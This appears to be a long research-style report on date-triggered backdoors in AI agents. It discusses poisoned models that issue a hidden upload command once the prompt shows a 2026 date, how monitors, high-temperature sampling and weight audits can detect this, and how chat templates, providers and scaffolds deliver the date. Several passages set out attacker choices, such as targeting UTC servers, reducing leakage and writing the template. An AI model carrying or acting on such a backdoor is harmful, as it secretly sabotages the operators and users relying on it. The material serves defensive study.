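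A monitor can also expose the backdoor well before its date by catching premature activations. If an agent issued one command for each of 1,000 ordinary requests, and 0.3% of the requests also set off the upload, the monitor would raise about 17 false alarms and three genuine ones. An operator who investigated every alarm would need to check about seven, on average, to find a real one. A monitor set to block flagged commands automatically could also stop the attack on the day itself.

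High-temperature sampling exploits the same weakness before deployment. The tester sends ordinary requests without the trigger, sets the temperature far above normal and looks for the payload. At temperature 2, the poisoned versions produced it in 2.1–4.1% of cases. The clean controls never produced it in 12,000 attempts at temperatures 1.5 and 2. With an alarm threshold of 0.5%, a test of 3,000 samples flagged all six poisoned versions and neither control.

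The researchers could count how often the payload appeared because they knew its exact text, which a real tester would not. The monitor's classifier could perhaps recognise suspicious commands instead, but the researchers did not try this with other payloads. An attacker can also reduce the leakage somewhat, since the versions trained with reinforcement learning leaked less than those without it. On the 4B model, the rate at temperature 2 fell from about 3% to 2.1% in the better of the two reinforcement learning versions, which was still far above the threshold.

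The weight audit compares a suspect model with the original it came from. For each block of weights, the researchers calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{suspect}}(x) - F_{\text{original}}(x) \right|,$$

where *F*(*x*) is the share of weights in the block that are no larger than *x*. If the two sets of weights have the same distribution, *D* is 0. The largest *D* in the poisoned 4B model was 0.0067, against 0.0030 in its clean control. In the 8B models the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280. Poisoned training had therefore moved the weights further in both sizes.

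These numbers are only useful when compared with a matching control. The clean 8B model had moved about four times as far from its original as the poisoned 4B model, so no single cut-off would work for both. To build a control, the defender needs to know how the publisher trained the suspect model, and a dishonest publisher can lie about that. Part of the difference between poisoned and clean models arose because the poisoned ones were trained for longer. When both were trained for the same number of steps, the 8B ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.25, below the researchers' proposed threshold of 1.3. The researchers had only one clean control per size, which is too few to show how much *D* varies between harmless models.

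Comparing benchmark scores, the detection method that takes the least extra work for anyone who already runs benchmarks, failed. *Sleeper Cell* had suggested that a fall in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, could reveal this kind of tampering. In *SilentCall*, the original 8B model scored 67.0, the poisoned one 55.6 and the clean control 55.3, so harmless training had caused the fall. On XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, the poisoned models did better than the controls. The only large gap in the expected direction was on BBQ, a test of social bias, where the poisoned 8B model scored about eight points below its control, but the 4B models showed no comparable gap. Benchmarks of this kind average over ordinary behaviour, which this backdoor leaves almost unchanged.

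The three successes may also depend on this particular backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested input filters, anomaly detection and model audits against backdoors in web-browsing and tool-using agents and found these defenses ineffective, though other detectors exist. Testing for an unknown date is harder and is discussed later.

### From one agent to many

If 1,000 deployments of a backdoored model with a 99.6% attack success rate each handled one request with a 2026 date, about 996 would activate on that request, and most of the others probably would on the next. Differences in when they activated would come mostly from when each agent next read the date, rather than from failures to recognise the trigger.

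Nobody has tested a year trigger on a population of agents. Pallakonda and colleagues measured one model at a time. The year was always in the system prompt, as in the training examples, but real deployments are less uniform. The researchers expect that a region, an account or a topic could work as well as a date, but they tested only the year, with one payload and one model family. Models with many more than eight billion parameters might behave differently.

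The experiments assume an unusually powerful attacker, a publisher who controls all of the training. Such a publisher can train many versions and release only the one that leaks least. Someone who can only slip examples into another developer's data would have to get roughly 1,000 of them past any checks, and could not choose the random seed.

Even a publisher loses control of a model after releasing it. Users may train the model further before the trigger date, and Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *SilentCall* did not test this, so its 99.6% figure applies to a freshly trained model and may be too high for one that users have adapted over two years. Third parties also often compress popular models to run on ordinary computers. Pallakonda and colleagues say that whoever compresses a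 model could add a backdoor and reach many users, but they did not test whether an existing backdoor survives compression.

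## How today's date gets into a model's input

*SilentCall* added a year to every system prompt. When other people deploy a model, the date has to come from the chat template, the hosting company, the agent scaffold, or the files, logs and emails an agent works with.

### From the clock to the chat template

The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released with open weights, are a simple example. According to OpenAI's documentation, their input should start with a short system message that includes these two lines:

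```
Knowledge cutoff: 2024-06
Current date: 2025-06-28
```

The first line never changes. The template produces the second with a small piece of code, which Carrigan, in *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes*, kept when updating the file:

```
"Current date: " + strftime_now("%Y-%m-%d")
```

When a request arrives, the software running the model calls the template. The function `strftime_now` reads the computer's clock, and the symbols in brackets format the date as year, month and day. The template joins the result to the rest of the prompt, and the software splits the full text into tokens for the model. On January 1, 2027, "Current date: 2027-01-01" would reach the model without the user typing or seeing it.

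Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, says in its guide *Writing a chat template* that `strftime_now` is equivalent to Python's ordinary date function. The date therefore comes from the machine that prepares the prompt, which is the user's own computer if the model runs there and usually a server in a data centre if the model is hosted.

Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation gives a similar pair of lines for the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models:

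```
Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023
Today Date: 23 July 2024
```

Writing a system prompt doesn't replace these lines. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a user named rstaruch posted output that showed the lines above rstaruch's own instructions, and someone from Meta's Llama team confirmed that this was intended.

Other templates handle the date differently. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined the templates of six models from five developers. The second column below applies their findings to 1 January 2027:

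| Model | Date in the prompt on 1 January 2027 | If the caller supplies a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 01 Jan 2027 | The date stays |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 Jul 2024, unless the serving software supplies another date | The date stays |
| SmolLM3 3B | 01 January 2027 | The date stays, unless the prompt contains an override command |
| gpt-oss 20B | 2027-01-01 | The date stays |
| Granite 3.3 8B | January 01, 2027 | The date disappears |
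| Mistral Small 24B | 2027-01-01 | The date disappears |

The chat templates for Granite and Mistral put the date in a default system message, which the caller's own system message replaces. Most businesses that deploy an agent probably write a system prompt for it, so the template is an unreliable way to deliver a date trigger to these two models. A test with no system prompt would wrongly suggest that it is reliable.

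Sources disagree about whether Llama 3.1's template automatically inserts the current date. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the models whose templates do. Zahran and colleagues found that the template never reads the clock and defaults to 26 July 2024. Their account is more specific, and rstaruch's output also has that date. Both descriptions can be true in practice, because the software that serves the model can pass today's date to the template. Otherwise, a Llama 3.1 deployment would still have a 2024 date line in 2027, which would not help activate a backdoor set to trigger in 2027.

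The six templates use four date formats, and the models' tokenizers split the date differently. Granite and Mistral tokenizers split the year into single digits, while the Llama, SmolLM3 and gpt-oss tokenizers split it into two tokens. These differences matter most to an attacker who slips poisoned examples into data that several developers might use, because the attacker can't know which format the finished model will receive. An attacker who publishes a backdoored model knows its template and can train on the matching format.

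A publisher can also write the template, which Hugging Face's software saves as a separate file alongside the model. An attacker could therefore add a date line to a model that previously had none. The line would look harmless because many legitimate templates have one. Users can edit or replace the file, but those who accept the default would give the model the current date, which the trigger depends on.

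Templates also change after release. In the Hugging Face discussion *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin noticed that an update a few days earlier had added the cutoff and date lines to every prompt. Another user complained that the hidden prefix was causing "massive headaches". An update like this can add or remove a deployment's date line without changing the model's weights.

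### Dates that the provider adds

Many organisations send requests to a provider's servers through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and never handle the template. The provider can add text before the request, and the customer cannot directly read the final prompt.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sent requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with an empty system prompt, and the model still gave the correct date. They then tested Qwen3, an open-weight model whose default template has no date, through OpenRouter, a widely used service that gives access to many models. The system prompt was again empty, and the model had no tools or internet access. When asked for today's date, it correctly answered 10 July 2026 and added that this was "based on your provided context".

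The model is very unlikely to have guessed the date correctly, so its answer is good evidence that something between the researchers and the model had inserted the date. Either OpenRouter or the company running the model on its behalf may have added it. A single answer can't show whether every Qwen3 request through OpenRouter gets a date.

The agents in *SilentCall* were also Qwen3 models. If a company ran one on its own server with the default template and no date in the system prompt, the template would not supply the 2026 trigger. If the company used the same model through a provider that inserts the date, the model would receive the date with every request. Whether the backdoor could activate would then depend on how the model was hosted.

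Anthropic's consumer apps are better documented. An earlier version of Anthropic's *System prompts* gave the current date as an example of the information that the Claude apps supply at the start of every conversation. A later version gives current models and products as its example instead, but this doesn't show that the apps stopped supplying the date. The later version also says that, for current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off, so other chats may have different text. Neither version covers API requests.

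Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for hidden details other than the date that might change from one request to the next, such as the user's location or the model's version, and found no evidence of them in the models and APIs they examined. If that holds more widely, the date is the only changing detail that an attacker could expect many unrelated deployments to share.

### Instructions in agent scaffolds

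An agent scaffold supplies its own instructions to the model, and these can include a date whether or not the template does. Published examples vary even within Meta's documentation, where the sample prompt for an agent with web search and a calculator service includes the two date lines, but the sample for an agent that writes and runs Python code includes neither.

A third example from Meta drops the date partway through a task. The first prompt includes the date and asks the model to choose a tool for a weather question. The next prompt returns the weather report but omits the date lines. In a scaffold that copied this example exactly, a date trigger could work only when the model was choosing the tool. In OpenAI's equivalent example for gpt-oss, the date remains after the tool call, so the model would read it again at every step.

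Developers can copy these formats, but a finished product may handle the date differently. The system prompts for some widely used agents aren't officially available. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps but not for its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*.

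### Dates in files, logs and command output

An agent can also find dates in its work outside of server logs. Emails have a sending date, file listings show when each file last changed, and a project's history records the date of every edit.

Dates in logs, emails and other documents are harder for a backdoor to use than a line that begins "Current date". An agent may read a log from March in October. An old project may contain no recent dates, and a single email thread can contain twenty dates. The latest date is often a reasonable guess at the present, but many ordinary documents mention future dates. In October 2026, for example, an agent could find "2027" throughout a budget for the following year or in a contract's expiry date.

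A backdoor that responded to any mention of 2027 would therefore activate early in some deployments. To avoid this, an attacker would have to train the model to ignore a year in a budget but respond to the same year in a date line or a fresh log entry. *SilentCall* doesn't show whether that would work, because its dates were always in the system prompt. It also doesn't test an agent whose system prompt and logs give different years. That could easily happen with Llama 3.1, whose date line may be stuck in 2024 while its tools return current timestamps.

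An agent with access to a command line can also get the date directly, since every major operating system has a command that prints it. Agents sometimes need the date for legitimate reasons, such as naming a backup file. A backdoor could in principle make an agent check the date before each task, so the attacker wouldn't have to rely on anyone else's date line. However, this would leave unnecessary commands in the logs for months before the attack.

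### When the date changes

Suppose a backdoor activates when a model's input gives a date in 2027. The new year reaches the world's time zones over 26 hours, starting with Kiribati's Line Islands, which are 14 hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the standard from which countries set their clocks. The last zone to reach it is 12 hours behind UTC and contains only uninhabited islands.

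| Time zone of the machine | When its date becomes 1 January 2027 (UTC) |
|---|---|
| Line Islands, Kiribati | 31 December, 10:00 |
| New Zealand | 31 December, 11:00 |
| Japan | 31 December, 15:00 |
| UTC, and the United Kingdom in winter | 1 January, 00:00 |
| New York | 1 January, 05:00 |
| California | 1 January, 08:00 |
| Twelve hours behind UTC | 1 January, 12:00 |

The date in a model's input depends on the time zone of the machine that fills it in, which may be far from the user. According to the documentation for *hf chat template*, software that renders these templates in the programming language Rust, Hugging Face's date function uses local time. Many operators set their servers to UTC regardless of location, so those servers would all change date at the same moment. The date line would change to 1 January at 11 a.m. on New Year's Day for a company in Sydney using such a server,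 and at 4 p.m. on New Year's Eve for one in San Francisco.

An attacker who wants the models to activate at the same time would therefore do better to target servers on UTC. Local dates would spread the activations out and give operators in later time zones some warning, as with the NuGet packages.

A change of date does nothing until the model handles another request. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and each one has a fresh date, the chance that a deployment has read the new date within *t* hours is

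$$P(\text{new date read within } t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

With two requests an hour, the chance is 86% after one hour. With one request a day, it is 4% after one hour and 63% after a day. So a group of busy customer service agents could activate almost together, while rarely used assistants would follow over several days.

Real requests don't arrive at random times, though, and midnight on New Year's Eve is one of the quietest times for office work. 1 January 2027 is a Friday, so many office agents would not receive a 2027 date until Monday 4 January, while agents that run automatically overnight would receive one within minutes or hours. An attacker who wanted the agents to activate together would do better to choose an ordinary working day, much as the attackers in South Korea struck on a weekday afternoon. The backdoor would then have to distinguish one day from the day before, which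 *SilentCall* did not test.

### Old and wrong dates

A date line can stay in the input after it stops being true. Zahran and colleagues explain that most of the templates they examined fill in the date when the software formats a request. If the scaffold calls the template again at each step, the date changes at midnight even in the middle of a task, but if it writes the date once and keeps the text, the date stays the same. OpenAI's software for preparing gpt-oss prompts has a setting for the "conversation start date", and its example fills this in by hand. An agent that starts a long job on 30 December 2026 could therefore still have a 2026 date in its input a week later.

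Caching can also give a model an old date. This happens directly when software stores the finished system prompt and sends it again the next day. Providers also often save money by reusing calculations for the beginning of a prompt when it is identical to an earlier one. This reuse doesn't by itself give the model an old date, because a new date changes the text and the provider has to repeat the calculation. But it gives developers a reason to keep the date fixed or leave it out of the opening text.

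Other errors last much longer. Zahran and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 had run on 27 September 2024 with a date line of 26 July, according to records from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. That model's template normally reads the clock, but it uses the July date when older software doesn't provide the date function. They also found that simple-evals, a set of tests from OpenAI, writes 1 April 2024 into two of its prompts whatever the actual date. A computer whose clock has reset may supply 1 January 1970 or 1 January 2000.

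If a backdoor activates "from 2027 onward", an outdated date in the model's input delays or prevents activation, and a date wrongly set in the future would activate it early. Developers sometimes set a clock forward to test software, so a few deployments could receive the trigger early even though no one is looking for a backdoor.

### How many requests have a date

The share of real requests that include today's date is unknown. Zahran and colleagues, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, studied the date because it can change a model's answers even without a backdoor. They examined templates, testing software and a few hosted models, but neither group sampled the requests that businesses send.

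The share of templates with a date line is a poor estimate of the share of requests that include the date. Five of the six templates in Zahran and colleagues' study take the current date from the clock, but the researchers chose models whose templates insert a date. Two of those five omit the date when the caller writes a system prompt. Qwen3's template has no date line, yet at least one route to the model added the date. One popular provider or scaffold could also account for more requests than hundreds of small deployments combined.

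Zahran and colleagues checked 16 conference papers whose experiments used a model with a template that inserts the current date. None of the papers stated which date the prompts contained, although 13 named the type of graphics processor. None of the released code included logs of the finished prompts.

The share of backdoored deployments with a correct date in their input is unknown, which limits any estimate of how many would activate at once. If the share were only half, a trigger that worked 99.6% of the time would still activate no more than about half of them. The share could be much higher for a particular target, such as a company that runs one scaffold everywhere, and an attacker who had seen that scaffold's instructions would know in advance whether they supply the date.

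An operator who runs a model directly can find out whether the template inserts the date by saving the complete text it produces. Customers of a hosted model can ask it for the date with an empty system prompt and no tools, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did. A correct answer is strong evidence that the provider inserts the date, but a wrong answer is less informative, because the inserted date may be old or the model may have ignored it.

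## How the date changes models that have no backdoor

The current date can also change the answers of a model that has no backdoor. If these accidental changes were large and affected many models on the same days, groups of agents could misbehave together on a date no attacker chose. Two research groups measured the effect in 2026, more than two years after some ChatGPT users suspected it.

### The winter-break hypothesis

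In late 2023, many people complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving shorter answers and sometimes explaining how to do a task instead of doing it. According to Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, the complaints about short, less detailed code began after OpenAI's developer event on 6 November. OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints on 8 December in a post from its ChatGPT account. It said that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November, that the change wasn't intentional and that "model behavior can be unpredictable".

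One person who replied to the post wondered whether language models got seasonal depression. They suggested that a model that imitates people and is given the date might be less useful in winter, because about 90% of people live in the northern hemisphere. This idea became known as the winter-break hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, GPT-4 had learned from its training data that people slow down in December, and it did the same when its system prompt gave a December date.

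Rob Lynch, whom CIO Dive identifies as head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the idea a few days later. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with a system prompt that set the month as either May or December, and collected 477 responses for each month. The responses averaged 4,298 characters with the May prompt and 4,086 with the December prompt, a difference of about 5%. He compared the averages with a t-test and got a p-value below 2.28 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. By that estimate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than once in four million experiments.

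Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard University, disputed the result, according to van der Watt's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (2023). He argued that the t-test was invalid because the response lengths weren't normally distributed, and he found no significant difference with a test he considered suitable. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* adds that he couldn't reproduce Lynch's result and thought the difference was too small for users to notice. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reports that someone else did reproduce the result, but doesn't treat it as conclusive.

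Ximalaya Technology Team gives the numbers for one failed replication, by an unnamed user who may have been Arawjo. It had 80 responses per month and a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual limit of 0.05. However, 80 responses were too few to settle the question. The t-test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error, and for the same difference and spread, the result grows with the square root of the sample size. Lynch's p-value corresponds to a *t* of about 5.2. If his effect was real, a replication with 80 responses per month should on average give

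$$t \approx 5.2 \times \sqrt{\frac{80}{477}} \approx 2.1,$$

which is barely above the 1.96 needed for significance. About 44% of such replications would fall short by chance. The failed replication therefore fits an effect of the size that Lynch reported about as well as it fits no effect.

A t-test can still be valid when response lengths aren't normally distributed. It compares averages, and the average of 477 responses is close to normally distributed unless a few responses are extremely long. Some alternative tests compare ranks instead, so they can give a different result on the same data without either test being wrong.

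A bigger problem is that Lynch compared only two months, on one task. He may well have shown that the two prompts produced answers of different lengths, but not that the season was responsible, since March and April might have differed just as much. Zahran and colleagues later found that switching between two arbitrary dates changed an answer's length by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. Those are changes in single answers, some longer and some shorter, so they aren't directly comparable with Lynch's averages, but they make a 5% difference on one task unsurprising.

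The timing also fits a change in the model better than a change in the season. The complaints began in early November, around the time of an update. CIO Dive notes that researchers from Stanford and Berkeley had already reported in July that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were getting significantly worse over time in some cases. In early February 2024, while it was still winter, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). None of this identifies the original cause. Semafor's Louise Matsakis noted that shorter answers saved OpenAI money, but the company had denied making the change on purpose.

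### A test of every date in 2024

The 2026 studies tested several models on many dates instead of two months. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each date in 2024 in the system prompt and gave nine models the same test questions. The models had between 4 billion and 120 billion weights and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and gpt-oss families. Everything else stayed fixed, and repeating a run with the same date gave identical output, so any difference between two dates came from the date itself. The researchers also had a model check the questions, and it found none whose answer depended on the date.

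For each model, the researchers subtracted the score on its worst date from the score on its best:

| Test | Task | Average gap, nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science, multiple choice | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| MMLU | Many academic subjects, multiple choice | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 3.8 points | 6.1 points |
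| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |

The sixth dataset covered translation from English into German, Finnish and Czech. The gap there reached 2.84 points of BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

A few points were enough to change which model ranked first. With the date set to 26 June 2024, Qwen3-Next ranked first on MMLU and the larger gpt-oss model second. With the date set to 27 June, those two models swapped places and the larger Llama model rose from fifth to third.

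The date mostly affects questions that the model is uncertain about. On MMLU, the smaller Llama model gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% when that answer stayed the same all year, but only 42% when it changed with the date. If two answers are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in probability can change which one the model chooses. Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the effect, because the smallest Gemma model gave an average probability of 89% even to answers that changed.

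The date has more chances to change a longer answer. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers read off the probability of a single answer token. In the mathematics test, the model wrote out a solution, so a different word early on could lead to a different calculation and result. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the smaller Llama model to reason step by step on MMLU, its score varied more with the date than when it answered immediately. Giving models five worked examples reduced the average multiple-choice gap only slightly, from 2.5 points to 2.3.

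The group also tested GPT-5.1, which gets the date from OpenAI's servers, on seven consecutive days in December 2025. Scores on GPQA varied by up to 4 points. They ran every test twice a day and got the same score both times. They attribute the variation to the date, which is plausible, but matching scores within a day don't rule out overnight changes to OpenAI's hardware or software.

### Why the gap between the best and worst date is so large

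The 14-point gap is between a model's best and worst days of the year, so it overstates how much performance typically changes from one date to another. Such a gap grows as more days are compared, even if the typical change stays the same.

Suppose a model's score on each date is its average score plus random noise that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For two dates chosen at random, the expected difference is

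$$E|X_1 - X_2| = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.1\sigma.$$

For 365 independent dates, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores would be about 5.9σ, or about five times the typical difference.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that the smaller Llama model's MMLU scores varied across dates with a standard deviation of 0.78% of the average score. The average was about 67%, so the standard deviation was roughly half a point, and two random dates would typically differ by about 0.6 points. The gap between the best and worst dates was 2.1 points, between three and four times as much. This ratio is lower than in the idealised case, but still large enough to mislead anyone who mistakes the best-to-worst gap for the effect of an ordinary change of date.

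The number of questions in a test also affects the size of the gaps. GPQA has 198 questions, so its largest gap of 6.1 points is a difference of 12 answers. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, but eight of the nine gaps that the researchers report for it are exact multiples of 1/132, which suggests that they used about a tenth of the questions. If so, the 14-point gap was a difference of about 19 answers. If the date affects each question independently, a test with ten times as many questions would have gaps about a third as large.

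The researchers say that the date matters more than other accidental differences, such as the batch size (how many requests the computer processes together), but their evidence is thin. On one model and one test, the standard deviation of scores across all the dates was 0.78% of the average score, compared with 0.61% across eight batch sizes and 0.48% across three types of graphics processor. Zahran and colleagues found almost no difference between the effects of date and batch size. A one-day change of date switched a median 4.3% of answers between correct and incorrect, and a change of batch size switched 4.2%.

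Dates don't seem to be special, either, since a model is slightly sensitive to any change in its system prompt. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions instead of the date, the spread was also 0.78%, and changing the user's stated location had a comparable effect.

### Answers that flip while the score stays still

A new date can change many more answers than the average score shows, so Zahran and colleagues counted how many questions switched between correct and incorrect. They tested six models on four benchmarks, with 96 questions in each combination, under nine plausible dates, meaning dates between 2024 and 2026, when someone might have run these models. Between two plausible dates, a median 6.6% of questions switched, but the score moved by a median of 2.3 points.

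The two numbers differ because some answers improve while others get worse. Let *a* be the share of questions that go from correct to incorrect and *b* the share that go the other way. Then

$$\text{share that flips} = a + b, \qquad \text{change in score} = |a - b|.$$

On HumanEval, changing the date flipped 20.5% of SmolLM3's answers, or about 20 out of 96, while its score moved by 3.5 points. If each flip were equally likely to help or hurt, the score would move by about 3.7 points on average, in either direction. The same calculation for the median flip rate of 6.6% gives 2.1 points, also close to the measured 2.3. So a new plausible date seems to change the uncertain answers without making the model systematically better or worse.

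The models varied widely, as these averages over all four benchmarks show:

| Model | Questions that flip | Answers whose text differs | Average change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 38% | 5% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 69% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 68% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 68% | 11% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 9.5% | 81% | 17% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 68% | 27% |

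The differences in text weren't all trivial. Zahran and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, compare pairs of answers to the same instruction without telling it which date had produced each answer. When the two answers differed, it consistently preferred one of them in 61% to 73% of comparisons.

The results of safety tests can also depend on the date. The researchers took 786 jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse) that had worked on Llama 3.2 3B with the date set to 26 April 2026. When they changed only the date, trying eight other plausible ones, 68% to 85% of the jailbreaks still worked on each. More than half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them. These failures don't show that the model was less safe in April 2026, because the researchers had kept only prompts that succeeded on that date. Some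 were borderline cases, and almost any other date would make a few of those fail. In a test of harmless requests that hadn't been selected in this way, no plausible date significantly changed how often a model refused.

### Evaluation software that leaves the date to the clock

Developers usually measure models with an evaluation stack, which is software that sends the test questions and scores the answers. Zahran and colleagues checked the code of eleven widely used stacks. None fixes the date that the chat template inserts, and none records it with the results.

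| When the stack applies the model's chat template | Evaluation stacks |
|---|---|
| By default | HELM, lighteval, OpenCompass, EvalPlus, BigCodeBench |
| Only if the user or a setting asks for it | lm-evaluation-harness, Open LLM Leaderboard v2, AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-Math |
| It leaves this to the server that runs the model | Arena-Hard-Auto, simple-evals |

Four of the stacks can at least save the complete prompt, from which someone could recover the date later. The Open LLM Leaderboard saves it in restricted-access logs, lm-evaluation-harness saves it if the user asks, HELM keeps it in a temporary store, and lighteval can save it on request or keep it in a temporary store. The other seven stacks don't save it.

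Leaving the date out of an evaluation's records could hide why a model with a date trigger changed its behavior. Suppose a company evaluates a backdoored model in December 2026 and again in January 2027 with the same settings. If the template reads the date from the clock, the second evaluation includes the trigger even though nobody meant to test for one. If the results change, engineers might suspect the hardware or a software update, because the date appears nowhere in the settings or the results. A company that runs the model itself can easily avoid this problem by setting a fixed date. The researchers' repeated runs matched exactly when the date and the other settings were fixed.

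### Dates in 1342 and 3846

Zahran and colleagues also wanted to know how much damage the worst possible date could do. They searched about 3.7 million date strings from the years 0000 to 9999, including impossible ones such as 31 February. At each step, they estimated how strongly every candidate would change the model's predictions, ran the model on up to 512 of those with the largest estimated effects, and moved to the one with the largest measured effect. After 50 steps, they measured the damage on questions that the search hadn't used.

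Only the two Llama models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.5 points on MMLU with a date in the year 3846, which cut its score roughly in half, and 28.1 points on GSM8K with a date in 1342. Llama 3.2 3B lost 18.8 points on MMLU with a date in 1941 and 20.8 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions, with a date in 1963. The largest loss among the other four models was 15.6 points, for gpt-oss at following instructions with a date in 2016. With that date, gpt-oss more often ran out of space before giving a final answer. The loss wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

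The Llama models still knew the answers but mostly refused to give them, often because the date seemed wrong. In Llama 3.2 3B, refusals accounted for 61% of the answers that went from correct to incorrect on MMLU and IFEval. The templates give December 2023 as the training cutoff, so a date in 1941 implies that the present comes before the end of the training data. When the researchers changed the cutoff so that 1941 and 1963 came after it, most of the loss disappeared. But setting the cutoff to the year 3000 also removed 40% to 61% of the loss, even though both dates still came before it, so the contradiction between the date and the cutoff can't be the whole explanation.

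The day and month mattered as well as the year. When the researchers tried 14 July in every year from 1 to 9999, Llama 3.1 8B never lost more than 5.2 points on MMLU or GSM8K. Its large losses came from particular combinations of day, month and year that neither random sampling nor the sweep through the years had found. A model with no backdoor can therefore react abruptly to one specific date, which complicates the use of date sweeps as a security test.

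Deployed models are unlikely to be given these dates. They are more likely to be given the 1970 and 2000 dates of a reset clock, which had about the same effect as random dates in the researchers' tests. On the plausible dates the researchers scored, no model lost more than 12.5 points compared with its baseline date, and no loss was statistically significant. But with only 96 questions per test, they could have missed small losses, and they didn't score all 1,096 plausible dates. A future model could also have a damaging date that falls on an ordinary working day.

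### Whether models have bad days together

Copies of one model share these accidental effects. If 1,000 deployments receive the same question with the same date line and settings, the date will push them all toward the same answer. This is in principle the same synchrony an attacker would get from a date trigger. But real deployments receive different questions, and the date changes only some of the answers, improving them about as often as it makes them worse.

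Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for three correlations in their multiple-choice results. A correlation is 1 if two quantities move together perfectly, −1 if they move in perfectly opposite directions, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Pattern | Comparisons | Range of correlations | Dates on which both scores moved the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady rise or fall over the year | 27 | −0.40 to 0.53 | Not applicable |
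| One model on two tests | 27 | −0.16 to 0.15 | 51% |
| Two models on one test | 108 | −0.17 to 0.25 | 51% |

The last column shows the share of dates on which both scores were above their yearly averages or both were below. Chance would give 50%. A model's poor score on a date was therefore almost no help in predicting whether another model would also score poorly, even one from the same family with the same chat template. It was no more help in predicting the same model's score on another test.

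The correlations over the year were centred near zero, with a median of 0.02, but some were too large to be noise. One model's score on one test had a correlation of 0.53, which means it tended to rise from January to December, while other scores tended to fall. Individual models can therefore have something like a seasonal pattern, but the pattern differs between models. Zahran and colleagues likewise found that the part of the date that mattered most depended on the model. January dates changed the output of Llama 3.2 3B about five times as much as its median date did, while Mistral and gpt-oss responded mainly to the year.

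The comparisons between models also give some evidence against the winter-break hypothesis. If many models had learned from human writing to slow down in December and January, their scores would have fallen in the same weeks, but the comparisons show no such shared drop. The first row of the table can't rule out the hypothesis by itself, because a model that slowed down in winter and recovered in spring might show no steady trend over a calendar year. However, neither group tested GPT-4 Turbo, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions isn't the same as the length or effort of a programming answer.

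If the models' scores move independently, bad days for all of them should be very rare. The chance that all nine models fall below their own averages on the same date is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^9 \approx 0.2\%,$$

or less than one day a year. Even on that day, most of the scores would be down by only a point or so. The calculation applies to multiple-choice tests. The researchers didn't report the same comparison for mathematics or programming, where the date had larger effects and which are closer to the work that agents do.

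The poisoned agents in *SilentCall* almost always issued the malicious command with a 2026 date and almost never with an earlier one, because their training had tied the command to that year. If an attacker planted the same rule in several models, they would all change in the same direction at the same date, unlike models that the date affects by accident.

The accidental effects could still hide a subtle payload. If a backdoor made an agent's work slightly worse from a certain date onward, a two-point drop at one company would look like ordinary variation. Across hundreds of companies with different tasks, the accidental changes would mostly cancel out and the drop would remain. A provider that could compare many customers' results would therefore be much more likely to notice the drop than any single customer, although it would still have to rule out a software update on the same day.

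## How models work out the year when nobody tells them

A model that receives no date can still answer when someone asks what year it is. The answer comes from its training data, so a model that gives 2023 as the current year will still give 2023 in 2027. A backdoor that relied on that answer would stay dormant unless something in the input pointed to a later year. A new prime minister's name in an email or an unfamiliar version number in a log might be enough.

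### Two measures of the assumed year

At Stanford University, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the year that models assume in two ways. The first uses grammar. The researchers gave each model an opening such as "In 2019 there" and recorded the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" put the year in the past, while "is", "are" and "will" put it in the present or future. The tense-based year is the first year for which the past tense becomes the less likely choice:

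$$Y_{\text{tense}} = \min\{\, y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future}) \,\}$$

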